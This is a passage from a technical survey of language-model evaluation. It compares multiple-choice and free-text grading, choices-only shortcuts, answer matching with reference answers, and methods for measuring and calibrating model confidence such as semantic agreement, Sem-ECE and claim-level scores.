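Raman and colleagues found that multiple choice was a good proxy for free-text performance when a model did all its reasoning before seeing the options and then immediately chose a letter. The rationale then cannot rely on eliminating options or testing the listed answers. This format doesn't work for most reasoning models, because they always reason again before choosing. The Qwen3 models were an exception because users can switch their reasoning off.

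Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026), in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, applied the same idea to agents that search a video for evidence over several steps. They revealed the options at the start, halfway through, or only after the search had finished. Even when the options came after the search, accuracy was within 3.4 points of ordinary multiple choice for all 18 combinations of agent and benchmark. For one agent, revealing the options this late closed 79% to 100% of the gap between open-ended and multiple-choice accuracy.

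Most of the advantage therefore came from choosing among the options at the end rather than using them to guide the search. Unlike the models that had to give a letter immediately, these agents could think about the options before choosing. Showing the options only after the search meant they couldn't influence which evidence the agents gathered, but the final score was still a multiple-choice score.

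Late options are therefore a useful compromise for testing rationale support, because the rationale is free-form and a program can still grade the letter. However, the letter may not match the answer in the rationale. Raman and colleagues had to allow for models that solved a problem correctly and then picked the wrong option. Recording the free-text answer before revealing the options, and judging the rationale against that answer, would be a sensible precaution, though none of these studies tested it.

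### Confidence when the right answer is always listed

Most models give too little weight to the possibility that none of the options is right, so a fixed list distorts their confidence more than it otherwise would. Eltahir and colleagues removed two of the five right answers from each pooled list and told the models that they could answer "none". Seven of the eight open-weight models still answered 87% to 100% of the questions whose right answer was missing, while Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 17%.

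Adding a "none of these" option to the ordinary multiple-choice questions lowered the rate to between 10% and 56%. But ten of the eleven models also became more likely to reject questions whose options included a right answer.

Raman and colleagues found a similar weakness when they replaced the right answer with "none of the above" in one of every *k* questions. A 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 model chose "none of the above" in only 58% of the cases where it was correct.

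Lucky guesses cause a different problem. A model that guesses correctly has no more reason to be confident than one that guesses wrongly, so no confidence score can fully separate right answers from wrong ones. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) works out the limit. If a model has accuracy *a* where chance is *c*, and it guesses at random whenever it doesn't know, the share of answers it knows is:

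$$K = \frac{a - c}{1 - c}$$

Gemma 3 12B scored 0.386 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions where random guessing scores 0.25. That gives *K* = 0.181, so the model guessed on the other 0.819 of the questions and got a quarter of those right, or 0.205 of the total. Lucky guesses therefore make up 53% of its correct answers.

Even an ideal confidence score would rank a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one only 73.5% of the time. The tested score did so 60.5% of the time, which looks less poor against that limit than against 100%. This limit assumes random guessing, which is a simplification because a model that can rule out one or two options guesses better than chance. In free text, a blind guess is rarely right, so the limit mostly disappears.

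Confidence read from option letters may also depend on how the letters are printed. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on image questions in 48 formats that differed only in details such as "A." or "(a)". On one benchmark, changing the format moved LLaVA-OV from second-lowest to first and changed its accuracy by nearly 50 points. One cause is that some models process "(A" as a single unit, so the letter never appears by itself. Accuracy varied less in newer models, with a range of about four points for two small versions of GPT-5.2. Rosenthal and colleagues measured accuracy rather than calibration, but the option-label formula uses the probabilities of those same letters.

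### Is answering without the question always a shortcut?

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, argue that high accuracy from the answer options alone does not prove that a model or a benchmark is flawed. They gave 12 models questions from three benchmarks, with and without the question text. All the models beat chance when they saw only the options, and GPT-5 reached 56% on ARC, a four-option school science test. Reasoning significantly improved accuracy in 25 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the question was present, but in only 15 when it was hidden.

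They then classified the strategies in 180 of the choices-only rationales for ARC. Some relied on shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements, looked for patterns or tried to work out the missing question. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the original 83% of the time if it chose the right option and 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one. Rationales with shallow cues were more likely to end in a wrong answer on ARC, though not on MMLU.

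Because rationales can be unfaithful, Balepur and colleagues ran three checks. In one, they planted duplicate or nonsensical options to see whether the rationales mentioned them. The rationales passed the checks, but the researchers still treat them only as "soft evidence".

Their argument corrects an overly simple reading of choices-only accuracy, and Chandak and colleagues also accept that a model may not use such clues when it has the question. But the argument is a weaker defence of multiple choice as a test of rationales. A user with an open question needs a reason to think that the answer is correct. Working out what an examiner probably asked takes skill, but it only gives a reason to think that an option was marked correct.

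Reading the rationales can also help repair questions. One ARC question asked what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, with a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle as options. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because it was the only item that didn't belong in a kitchen. Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, and the model no longer found the right answer.

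*BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flawed questions, automates part of this check. It prompts a model to answer from the options and guess the question. A judge then decides whether someone who could answer the guessed question could probably answer the real one.

### Why filtering out the easy guesses is not enough

One repair is to delete every question that a model can answer from the options alone, but other models may still be able to answer many of the remaining questions this way. Ovcharov (2026) tried this repair in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, using 11,990 questions from Ukraine's official examination for judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 38% correctly from the options alone, where chance is 25%. Ovcharov showed it each set of options in eight random orders and removed the questions it got right at least five times. On the 8,128 questions that remained, Haiku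 scored 20%, but GPT-5.6 scored 52% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49%, still without seeing the questions.

A score above chance can also come from a habit of choosing a particular letter, rather than from clues in the options. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29% on the filtered set, but it chose A 92% of the time, and A was right in 29% of the questions. After Ovcharov subtracted the score that each model's letter habits alone would produce, four of 18 models still had a sizeable advantage: GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

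These models may simply know the law. One question is about what a child under 14 may do independently, and its options include "perform minor everyday transactions" and "perform various everyday transactions". Anyone who remembers the wording of Ukraine's civil code can choose "minor" without reading the question. The examination had been public since 2024, but Ovcharov found no evidence that the advantage came from memorising the questions.

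Rewriting the wrong options did not remove the clues either. When Ovcharov replaced them with correct answers to other questions, Sonnet's accuracy when shown only the options fell from 39% to 17%. A score well below chance also shows that the options contain a clue, because a test-taker could learn to avoid the option that looks best.

The same test found no leak in LEXam, a benchmark drawn from Swiss law exams. Its four-choice questions list several statements and offer options such as "i and iii", which mean nothing on their own. GPT-5.6 and Sonnet both scored 23% without the questions. This format prevents a model from finding clues in the options alone, but a model that sees the whole question can still use elimination.

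### Turning multiple-choice questions into open ones

Removing the options avoids these problems, but many questions don't make sense without them. "Which of the following is a mammal?" has thousands of correct answers once the list is gone.

Raman and colleagues filtered out such questions by removing any that contained phrases like "which of the following" or ended mid-sentence, which reduced MMLU-Pro from 12,032 questions to 7,130. Rules like these miss questions that are well formed but vague, such as "What is an important function of the liver?", which has many good answers.

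Chandak and colleagues therefore asked people to check whether each question was specific enough to answer without the options and had only one correct answer. Two annotators agreed that 493 questions from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond met both conditions. This stricter filter removed more than half the questions and left a higher proportion of science and mathematics questions, so results on the filtered set may not represent the original benchmark.

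Rewriting keeps more questions. *IndustrialKnowEval* (2026), a benchmark of industrial knowledge, publishes a prompt that a model used to convert 1,050 items. The model receives the original question, the correct option and the source passage, and writes an open question with a reference answer. The prompt sets these conditions:

- The question must not list options, reveal the answer or hint at its range.
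- The question must have a definite answer that someone can check.
- The correct option and the source passage must directly support the reference answer, which must not add anything that is missing from the passage.
- The question and answer must make sense without the original item.

If the original question had several correct options, the new question states how many points the answer should contain. A person should still check a sample, because a small change in wording can make a different answer correct.

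When a question has several valid answers, the reference should list as many as possible. The number of valid answers is also worth recording because it affects confidence. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) found that as the number of correct answers rose, Llama 3.1 70B became more accurate but less confident under most methods of measuring confidence. A low confidence score on such a question may only mean that the model's confidence was split between correct answers.

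The safest design is to ask the same retained questions in both formats, as Raman and colleagues did to measure accuracy. Evaluating rationale support this way would also require scoring the rationales in each format with the same judge and criteria, which none of these studies did.

### Grading by answer matching

In *answer matching*, a model is given the question, a reference answer and the response under test, and judges whether the response means the same as the reference. The model doesn't have to solve the problem itself. An evaluation of open-ended answers needs both answer matching and a judge of rationale support, such as CoRA's.

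Chandak and colleagues first tested matching on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. Software can check these answers exactly, which provides a ground truth. They measured agreement with Scott's π:

$$\pi = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is how often two graders agree and $P_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. If both mark half the answers as correct, $P_e$ is 0.5. Agreement on 63% of answers then gives a π of 0.26, and agreement on 98.5% gives 0.97.

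| Method | Agreement with ground truth (π) |
|---|---|
| Answer matching, DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) | 0.98 |
| Answer matching, Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters) | 0.97 |
| Judging without a reference answer, DeepSeek V3 | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, with each option judged separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

The reference answer mattered far more than the grader's size. For multiple choice, 85% of the disagreements were questions the model got right with options but wrong in free text.

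Judging each option separately gave an accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but its agreement with the ground truth was only 0.43. The two methods marked different answers correct. This would be a serious problem for a calibration study, which has to compare the model's confidence in each answer with whether that answer was right.

For MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, where software cannot check the answers, people graded 800 responses from four models against reference answers. Recent models that compared responses with these references agreed with the human graders about as well as the humans agreed with each other, and even Qwen3 4B came close. Models that judged without a reference agreed with the human graders less often, mostly because they accepted wrong answers, and multiple-choice scoring agreed even less.

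The change of format also moved several models up or down the rankings, and accuracy on the GPQA-Diamond questions fell by more than 20 points across models. Matching did not cost more overall, because models wrote longer responses when they were given options.

A smaller experiment also suggests that the reference answer is important. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) used 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. Removing the detailed marking criteria but keeping the official answer made no measurable difference to the grades.

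It may be best to show the matching model only the committed answer, because explanations made the judges in Cai and colleagues' study more lenient. However, those judges had no reference answer to compare with.

### When matching fails

The strong results for matching come from questions with one short, definite answer. Piercy and colleagues tested a much harder case, EgoSchema, a benchmark whose answers describe what happens in a video. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 81% when given the answer options. Two grading models compared its free-text answers with the text of the correct option; one accepted 23% and the other 30%. When a model instead chose the option closest to each free-text answer, accuracy was 74%.

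These numbers measure different things. A vague description can be closer to the right option than to the other four without containing everything in the reference. Piercy and colleagues report no human grades for these answers, so it isn't clear how many were good enough. Grading descriptive answers requires criteria that specify which details matter, and a check against human graders. Leelawat and Griffin (2026), in *Watson & Holmes*, did such a check when they built an automated grader for open-ended answers to detective puzzles.

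An incomplete reference is especially risky when studying confidence. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, found that exact text matching rejected 42% of correct answers. They used its grades on 141 answers to choose rules for adjusting the model's confidence. The adjusted confidence had a Brier score 0.239 better than the original when measured against those same grades, but 0.103 worse when measured against human grades. The rules had scored well by lowering confidence in correct answers that exact matching had rejected.

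Feng and colleagues address this by accepting any answer that matches the reference and checking the others against evidence found by searching for the question. On 400 human-labeled answers, this grader's average error rate across right and wrong answers was 7.7%, compared with 11.2% for the best of eight traditional graders.

Matching doesn't suit tasks such as proofs, translations and computer programs, which can be correct in too many ways to list. If the task is to draw a network that contains a loop, checking the drawing for a loop is easier than deciding whether it is equivalent to a reference. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could fool the matcher with vague answers or several answers at once. Requiring a single, definite answer reduces that risk.

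### When multiple choice is still the right format

Multiple choice is the natural format when the real task is to choose from a fixed list, such as assigning a patient to one of five levels of urgency. Because the options are part of the task, elimination is a legitimate way to reach an answer. Splitting confidence among the options is also meaningful, provided the list covers every case.

Multiple choice is also useful when there is no reliable free-text reference answer, or when exact grading matters more than realism. For example, if the right answer is removed from the list, a program can check whether the model declines to answer. Chandak and colleagues suggest reporting multiple-choice results alongside matching, since a model that does well only under matching may be exploiting the grader.

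If an evaluation does use options, they should be similar in kind, and the model should reason before it sees them. Ovcharov recommends publishing each model's choices-only accuracy next to its ordinary score, after subtracting the accuracy it would get from favoring certain answer letters. Choices-only accuracy has to be measured again for every new model, since options that don't help one model guess the answer can still help another a lot.

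## Measuring confidence in a free-form answer

CoRA's confidence formula needs a fixed list of options, which an open question doesn't have. An open question also allows many wordings of the same answer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model asked for the capital of France, which might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris".

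Suppose a model gives these probabilities to complete responses when asked for the capital of Australia:

| Response | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 0.45 |
| "It's Canberra" | 0.20 |
| "The capital is Canberra" | 0.15 |
| "Sydney" | 0.15 |
| Anything else | 0.05 |

The likeliest response has a probability of only 0.45, but the model answers Canberra at least 80% of the time. Its confidence in that answer is the total for every response *z* that means the same thing:

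$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) = \sum_{z \text{ means the answer}} P(z \mid \text{question})$$

Nobody can list every wording, so researchers either estimate this total or measure something else in its place.

### Four replacements for the option formula

| Measure | What it captures | What it needs | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | How predictable the answer's exact wording is after the text before it | Access to the model's probabilities | Almost none |
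| Self-check | The probability of "yes" when the model is asked whether its answer is correct | Access to the model's probabilities | One short request |
| Stated confidence | The number the model writes when asked how sure it is | Text only | A few words, or one short request |
| Agreement | The share of repeated responses that give the same answer | Text only, plus a way to group responses by meaning | A full response for every sample, plus the grouping |

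Many commercial models don't provide their probabilities, which leaves only the last two. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared 24 methods that work from text alone, using four models and four dataset settings. No method was best across all of them. On open-ended questions, the methods that generally did well compared several candidate answers, combined stated confidence from several samples, or mixed different kinds of signal.

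### Token probability

Models write in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. The probability of a whole answer *y* is the product of the probabilities of its *L* tokens:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} P(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x)$$

Here *x* is all the text before the answer, and $y_{<l}$ is the part of the answer already written. The product shrinks as answers get longer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of four tokens scores 0.66 and an answer of ten tokens scores 0.35. A common correction uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.9 in both cases. Neither version adds up the probabilities of different wordings of the same answer.

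Both versions also depend heavily on *x*. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers from five open-weight models on four question-answering datasets and changed only the text in front of each answer. The answers had an average score of 0.149 when placed directly after the question and 0.732 when placed after the prompt that had originally produced them.

The ranking of the answers changed too. Kim and Kang measured it with *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The AUROC of token probability rose from 0.568 under one prompt to 0.757 under the other. The models' stated confidence scored 0.702, so it looked better than token probability under the first prompt and worse under the second. When a model scores its own answer, Kim and Kang recommend reading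 the token probability under the prompt that produced the answer.

Their models answered without reasoning first. A rationale is also text that comes before the answer, and it often names the answer before the model gives its final answer. Fu and colleagues showed that reasoning raises the probability of the chosen option on multiple-choice questions. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) used questions about images to look for the cause.

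They blanked out every mention of the final answer in the rationales of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model and then recalculated the probability of the answer. They scored how well that probability ranked right answers above wrong ones, from 0 for a random order to 1 for a perfect one. On OK-VQA, a set of open-ended questions, the results were:

| Text before the answer | Ranking score |
|---|---|
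| No rationale | 0.498 |
| The full rationale | 0.141 |
| The rationale with mentions of the answer blanked out | 0.475 |
| The rationale with the same number of random tokens blanked out | 0.210 |

The full rationale made token probability nearly useless for ranking, and hiding the answer restored most of what was lost. Token probability after a rationale therefore largely reflects how clearly the conclusion already appears in the text. The experiment was harder to interpret on MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about images, because blanking out random tokens did substantial damage there.

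Other methods average token probabilities over the whole rationale instead of over the answer. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) examined one of them, DeepConf, and found that much of what it detected was the length of the reasoning.

### Asking the model

A self-check shows the model its own answer and asks whether it is correct. The confidence is the probability of "yes" as a share of the two possible replies:

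$$C = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}$$

This uses the same option formula, with two options that suit any question. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues introduced a version called P(True) in 2022.

Stated confidence is even simpler to measure, since the model just writes a number. In one variant that Wang and Zhang describe, the model proposes several answers, adds "none of the above", and gives them probabilities that add up to 1. This also provides a list of options, as in a multiple-choice question, although the right answer may not be on it.

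P(True) and stated confidence both performed poorly in the largest comparison, *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026), which collected 685,000 long responses to science and mathematics questions from up to 20 models. P(True) was close to 1 for many models whether or not the answer was right. Stated confidence mostly took a few high values, and for instruction-tuned models it did not correlate with accuracy. Some reasoning models did slightly better, especially the gpt-oss family on hard questions.

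A confidence score that is nearly always the same cannot be corrected afterwards. Standard corrections raise or lower scores to match accuracy, but they assume that higher scores go with better answers.

Kim and Kang tested stated confidence more directly by giving models an answer and asking only for the probability that it was correct. The reference answer received just 0.056 more confidence on average than a plausible wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. In 46% of pairs the two received the same confidence, and in 22% the wrong answer received more. Absurd answers did receive low confidence, with the right answer to a different question averaging 0.183. One correct wording of an answer could receive 0.114 more confidence than another.

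### Agreement between responses

Agreement measures confidence as the share of repeated responses that reach the answer. This share directly estimates the total in the formula at the start of this section, and the model doesn't have to assess its own answer. The difficulty is deciding which responses give the same answer.

The idea of grouping responses by meaning comes from *semantic entropy*, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in 2023 and Farquhar and colleagues developed further in *Nature* in 2024. The method samples several responses and puts two in the same group if each entails the other. It then measures how spread out the groups are:

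$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of responses in group *k*. If 12 of 20 responses mean Canberra and 8 mean Sydney, the entropy is 0.67 using natural logarithms. If all 20 mean Canberra, it is 0. Entropy measures uncertainty about the question rather than confidence in one answer, and it can exceed 1. The group's share, here 0.60 for Canberra, is easier to use for calibration.

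Agreement holds up better than token probability when models reason. In Welch and colleagues' tests on MathVista, adding reasoning lowered the ranking score of token probability from 0.432 to 0.219 and raised the score for agreement from 0.345 to 0.684. But on a test of recognising pet breeds, where reasoning lowered accuracy, the score for agreement fell from 0.525 to 0.264.

Müller and colleagues also found that, of four methods, only agreement was well calibrated. But Nakkiran and colleagues tested models from four families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, and found that agreement was reliably calibrated only for *base models*, and only when they answered without reasoning. The answers they tested were a single word, a full sentence or step-by-step reasoning. Base models have not yet been tuned to follow instructions, and people normally use models that have.

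The proposed explanation for this calibration is that training corrects mismatches between a base model's confidence and its accuracy. Suppose a model assigns 70% probability to its top answers but only 60% of them are correct. Shifting some probability away from those answers would improve its predictions, so training should remove the mismatch. To make that adjustment, the model must be able to predict how likely it is to give each answer before it starts writing. This is plausible for a short factual answer but much harder when the answer depends on a long calculation the model has not yet done. Instruction tuning also replaces the original training goal, so it can undo the calibration.

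The two studies measured different things, which may account for some of the disagreement. Müller and colleagues used arithmetic questions and multiple-choice questions, for which models judged each option separately as right or wrong. Their main summary measure was the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, which can be high even when confidence is too high in every bin. The safest reading is that more agreement usually means a better chance of being right, but 80% agreement doesn't necessarily mean an 80% chance.

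### One rationale or many

Repeated sampling also changes what confidence refers to. Suppose a model answers the question about Australia's capital 20 times, writing a new rationale each time. It concludes Canberra in 12 runs and Sydney in 8, and after each rationale it gives its conclusion a probability of 0.98. That 0.98 is its confidence given one rationale, while its confidence in Canberra across rationales is 12/20, or 0.60.

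These numbers don't conflict. For a question *q*, an answer *a* and the possible rationales *r*, they are related by:

$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_r P(r \mid q)\,P(a \mid q, r)$$

If the remaining 0.02 in each run goes to the other city, the average probability of Canberra is (12 × 0.98 + 8 × 0.02) / 20 = 0.596. Nearly all the uncertainty is about which rationale the model will write, and little remains once it has written one.

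A user normally sees only one of the runs. If that run is one of the eight that ended in Sydney, the confidence across runs for its answer is 0.40, not 0.60. Kim and Kang state the general rule that the confidence score and the correctness label must refer to the same answer.

Confidence given a single rationale is the natural measure to compare with that rationale's support, because the judge's score and the probability then concern the same text. Xiong and colleagues used it for the alignment error. But the probability is nearly always close to 1 by the time the rationale ends, so the alignment error mostly measures how far the support score falls short of 1, as CoRA's MedQA results showed.

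Agreement varies more from question to question, but all runs that reach the same answer share the same value. Suppose two of the 12 Canberra rationales have support scores of 0.95 and 0.40. With agreement at 0.60, the gap between support and agreement is 0.35 for the good rationale and 0.20 for the poor one. The poor rationale would look better aligned because the model sometimes writes a different rationale altogether.

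It might be fairer to compare agreement with the average support score of all the rationales that reached the answer. This would show whether a model's arguments for an answer are, on average, as strong as its tendency to give that answer. None of these studies tested this comparison, so it is a reasoned extension of CoRA, not an established measure. Until someone tests it, it is sensible to compare each rationale's support with the confidence given that rationale, use agreement to study calibration, and report the two separately.

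Measuring the answer's probability earlier in the rationale doesn't solve the problem either. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) tracked the probability of the final answer through models' reasoning and found that it was usually close to either its starting level or its final one. In most cases a single sentence caused the jump. The model gemma-4-26B often settled on its answer after writing only 13% to 23% of its reasoning, whereas gpt-oss-20b took 43% to 68%. Measuring at a fixed point would therefore be too early for some models, which had not yet settled on an answer, and long after others had.

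Confidence given one rationale can also be used to catch an answer that doesn't follow from its own reasoning. *TrAC* (2026) gives the example of a model whose reasoning reaches *x* − 2 = 8 but whose answer is 8. The 8 may have a high probability because it has just appeared in the text. When the method adds "The final answer is" to the finished reasoning and asks the model to continue, the model writes 10, which shows that the original answer didn't follow from the reasoning.

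### Sem-ECE, step by step

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, turn agreement into a complete calibration test called Sem-ECE. It works as follows:

1. Ask the model the same question *n* + *m* times.
2. Have a judge group the responses by meaning.
3. Set aside *m* of the responses and call the other *n* the selection samples.
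4. Take the commonest answer among the selection samples as the committed answer.
5. Measure how often that answer appears, either in the same selection samples or in the held-out ones.
6. Grade the committed answer against a reference, repeat for every question, and calculate ECE as usual.

In symbols, $\hat{\pi}_N(k)$ is the share of selection samples in group *k*, and $\hat{\pi}_E(k)$ is the share of held-out samples in it. The committed answer $\hat{z}$ and the two versions of confidence are:

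$$\hat{z} = \arg\max_k \hat{\pi}_N(k), \qquad \hat{c}_1 = \hat{\pi}_N(\hat{z}), \qquad \hat{c}_2 = \hat{\pi}_E(\hat{z})$$

Suppose there are ten selection samples and ten held-out samples. Six of the selection samples mean Canberra, three mean Sydney and one means Melbourne, so the committed answer is Canberra. Only four of the held-out samples mean Canberra. The same-sample confidence is therefore 0.6 and the held-out confidence is 0.4. Both the answer and these scores stay the same even if Sydney is the most common answer among the held-out samples, because those samples are used only to score the answer already chosen.

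The same-sample estimate is too high on average because an answer may be chosen partly by luck, and the samples that led to its selection also count towards its confidence. Economists call this the winner's curse. The held-out samples were not used to choose the answer, so they give an unbiased estimate of how often the model produces it. This estimate is too low only as a measure of how often the model produces its most likely answer, because the selection samples sometimes pick a different one.

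A simple case shows the size of both effects. Suppose a model answers Canberra 60% of the time and Sydney 40%, and an evaluator draws ten selection samples, settling ties with a coin toss. The same-sample confidence averages 0.65. Sydney is selected about 27% of the time, and in those cases the held-out confidence averages 0.40 instead of 0.60, so it averages 0.55 overall.

Both biases shrink with more samples and almost vanish when one answer is far ahead. A consistent gap between the two versions is therefore a sign of a hard question, on which the leading answers are close. A gap on a single question with ten samples of each kind could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues reduced this noise by drawing 50 responses per question, randomly splitting them into halves of 25 ten times, and averaging the results.

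The held-out version is better for measuring confidence in the committed answer, which is the purpose when evaluating rationale support, because it gives an unbiased estimate of that confidence. It needs twice as many samples for the same precision, unless the evaluator reuses samples through random splits.

### Results for five commercial models

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Grok 4.20 without reasoning, and Mistral Large. They used three sets of open-ended questions: SimpleQA, which asks for short facts; PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things; and Humanity's Last Exam. For comparison, they asked for a stated confidence with each of the 50 responses and averaged the 50 values.

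Held-out agreement had the lowest ECE on 12 of the 15 model–benchmark pairs, and stated confidence had the lowest on the other three. These are those three pairs, followed by two more typical ones:

| Benchmark | Model | Accuracy | ECE, stated | ECE, same-sample | ECE, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.482 | 0.203 | 0.353 | 0.345 |
| PopQA | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.505 | 0.277 | 0.397 | 0.389 |
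| PopQA | Mistral Large | 0.389 | 0.472 | 0.480 | 0.474 |
| SimpleQA | GPT-5.4 | 0.336 | 0.515 | 0.198 | 0.179 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.4 | 0.101 | 0.680 | 0.470 | 0.452 |

For Mistral Large on PopQA, stated confidence and held-out agreement differed by only about 0.001. Stated confidence was clearly better only for Claude Opus 4.6, on SimpleQA and PopQA.

On SimpleQA, Claude's average agreement was 0.835, but its accuracy was only 0.482. The difference of 0.353 matches its same-sample ECE, as happens when a model is overconfident at every level of confidence. Claude often repeated the same wrong answer, and more samples would only give a more precise estimate of how often it does so. Its stated confidence was lower and happened to be closer to its accuracy.

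The held-out version had a lower ECE than the same-sample version on all 15 pairs, but only by 0.006 to 0.020. The held-out ECE ranged from 0.17 to 0.67. For these models, agreement overstates accuracy, and that matters much more than which version is used.

A lower ECE doesn't prove that an estimate is better either. When a model is overconfident, any method that lowers its confidence tends to reduce ECE. Wang and colleagues show mathematically that on some moderately close questions, the held-out version has the lower ECE but is further from the value that unlimited samples would give.

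Wang and colleagues counted responses with no readable confidence number as completely certain, which could make stated confidence look worse in their comparison. They also compared the methods only by ECE, so their results don't show which one best separates right answers from wrong ones.

### Choices that change agreement

The number of samples limits the possible confidence scores. With four samples, a sampled answer can only score 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 or 1, so many questions get the same score. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to get more information from each sample. The method converts overlapping 30-word stretches of the rationale into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measures how close a stretch near the end comes to each candidate answer.

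The method combined this score with stated confidence and an estimate of whether the model could reach the right answer at all. With four samples, the combination had a median AUROC of 0.78 on three multiple-choice benchmarks, compared with 0.71 for ordinary agreement among eight samples. The method used the next-to-last stretch because the last one often just restates the answer. On GPQA Diamond, an option was less likely to be right when the last stretch was close to it. The method needs candidate answers to measure against, so for open questions another model has to propose them.

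Agreement also depends on *temperature*, a setting that controls how much a model's responses vary. At a temperature of zero, a model gives nearly the same response every time, so agreement would be close to 1 on every question, including those the model gets wrong. Agreement scores from different temperatures may therefore not be comparable. Müller and colleagues kept the temperature fixed and didn't measure its effect.

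The grouping step can also fail. If the judge puts "75 pounds" and "£75" in separate groups, confidence will be too low, and if it groups "1913" with "the early 20th century", confidence may be too high. An ambiguous question can also have several reasonable answers, which lowers agreement even when the model has the relevant knowledge. Müller and colleagues consider these problems and repeated errors like Claude's the main threats to the method. They expect grouping to be harder for open-ended answers than for the numbers and options in their own tests.

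It makes sense to group responses by the same standard used to match answers. Otherwise two responses could be in the same group for confidence but receive different grades for correctness. A person should check samples of both the groups and the grades.

### Confidence in the claims of a long answer

A long answer can be partly right, so a single confidence score doesn't show which parts to trust. The usual remedy is to split the answer into claims and score each one. Each claim should state only one thing and make sense by itself, with names in place of pronouns.

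Suppose a model is asked to describe Canberra, and its answer contains four claims:

| Claim | Confidence | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra is the capital of Australia. | 0.98 | Yes |
| Australia's federal parliament sits in Canberra. | 0.95 | Yes |
| Canberra was founded in 1913. | 0.80 | Yes |
| Canberra has more than a million inhabitants. | 0.30 | No |

Any of the four measures can be used to estimate confidence in a claim. Agreement is then the share of other responses that contain or entail the claim. A response that never mentions the founding date lowers agreement on the third claim as much as one that gives a different date, so low agreement may mean only that a detail is optional. Asking the model a separate question about each claim would distinguish omissions from contradictions, but would take more compute.

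Calibration then works as it does for whole answers, except that each claim is one item. An answer with 40 claims influences the result ten times as much as an answer with four, so calculating the error for each answer and averaging is also worthwhile. Claims from the same answer also tend to be right or wrong together, so any margin of error should come from resampling whole answers rather than individual claims.

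Some evaluations require one number for the whole answer. The mean of the four confidences above is 0.76 and the minimum is 0.30. If each claim's confidence is calibrated, the mean estimates the share of claims that are correct, here 0.75. The mean is little help in judging whether the answer is free of errors.

The minimum is closer to the chance that every claim is right, but it is only an upper limit, because that chance can't exceed the chance that the weakest claim is right. If the four claims were independent, the chance that all were right would be 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.22, below the minimum of 0.30. The minimum also tends to fall as an answer gets longer, since each extra claim might get a low score.

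The choice between the mean and the minimum should depend on how the evaluation grades correctness. The mean suits a grade based on the share of correct claims, and the minimum suits a grade that fails an answer for any error. If the response consists of a short committed answer and a rationale, neither is suitable as confidence in that answer, and it is better to measure confidence in the committed answer on its own.

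### Two studies of claim-level confidence

Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, tested a method that works without training the model. GPT-4o mini splits each answer into claims of at most 15 words. The confidence in claim *i* combines two signals:

$$\text{conf}_i = \alpha\,\text{freq}_i + (1-\alpha)\,\text{ver}_i$$

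Here freq is the share of sampled responses that contain the claim. For closed models, ver is a stated confidence, and for open-weight models it is the geometric mean of the claim's token probabilities. Abbasli and colleagues chose the weight α separately for each model, using questions held back from the test. They also adjusted the scores to match the accuracy of claims, not of whole answers. An answer's overall score could be the mean or the minimum of its claim scores.

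They tested six models on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, and on TruthfulQA, which contains common misconceptions and false premises. The best result was for GPT-4o on TriviaQA:

| Method | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability of the answer | 0.090 | 0.163 | 0.765 |
| The same, adjusted after the fact | 0.096 | 0.165 | 0.765 |
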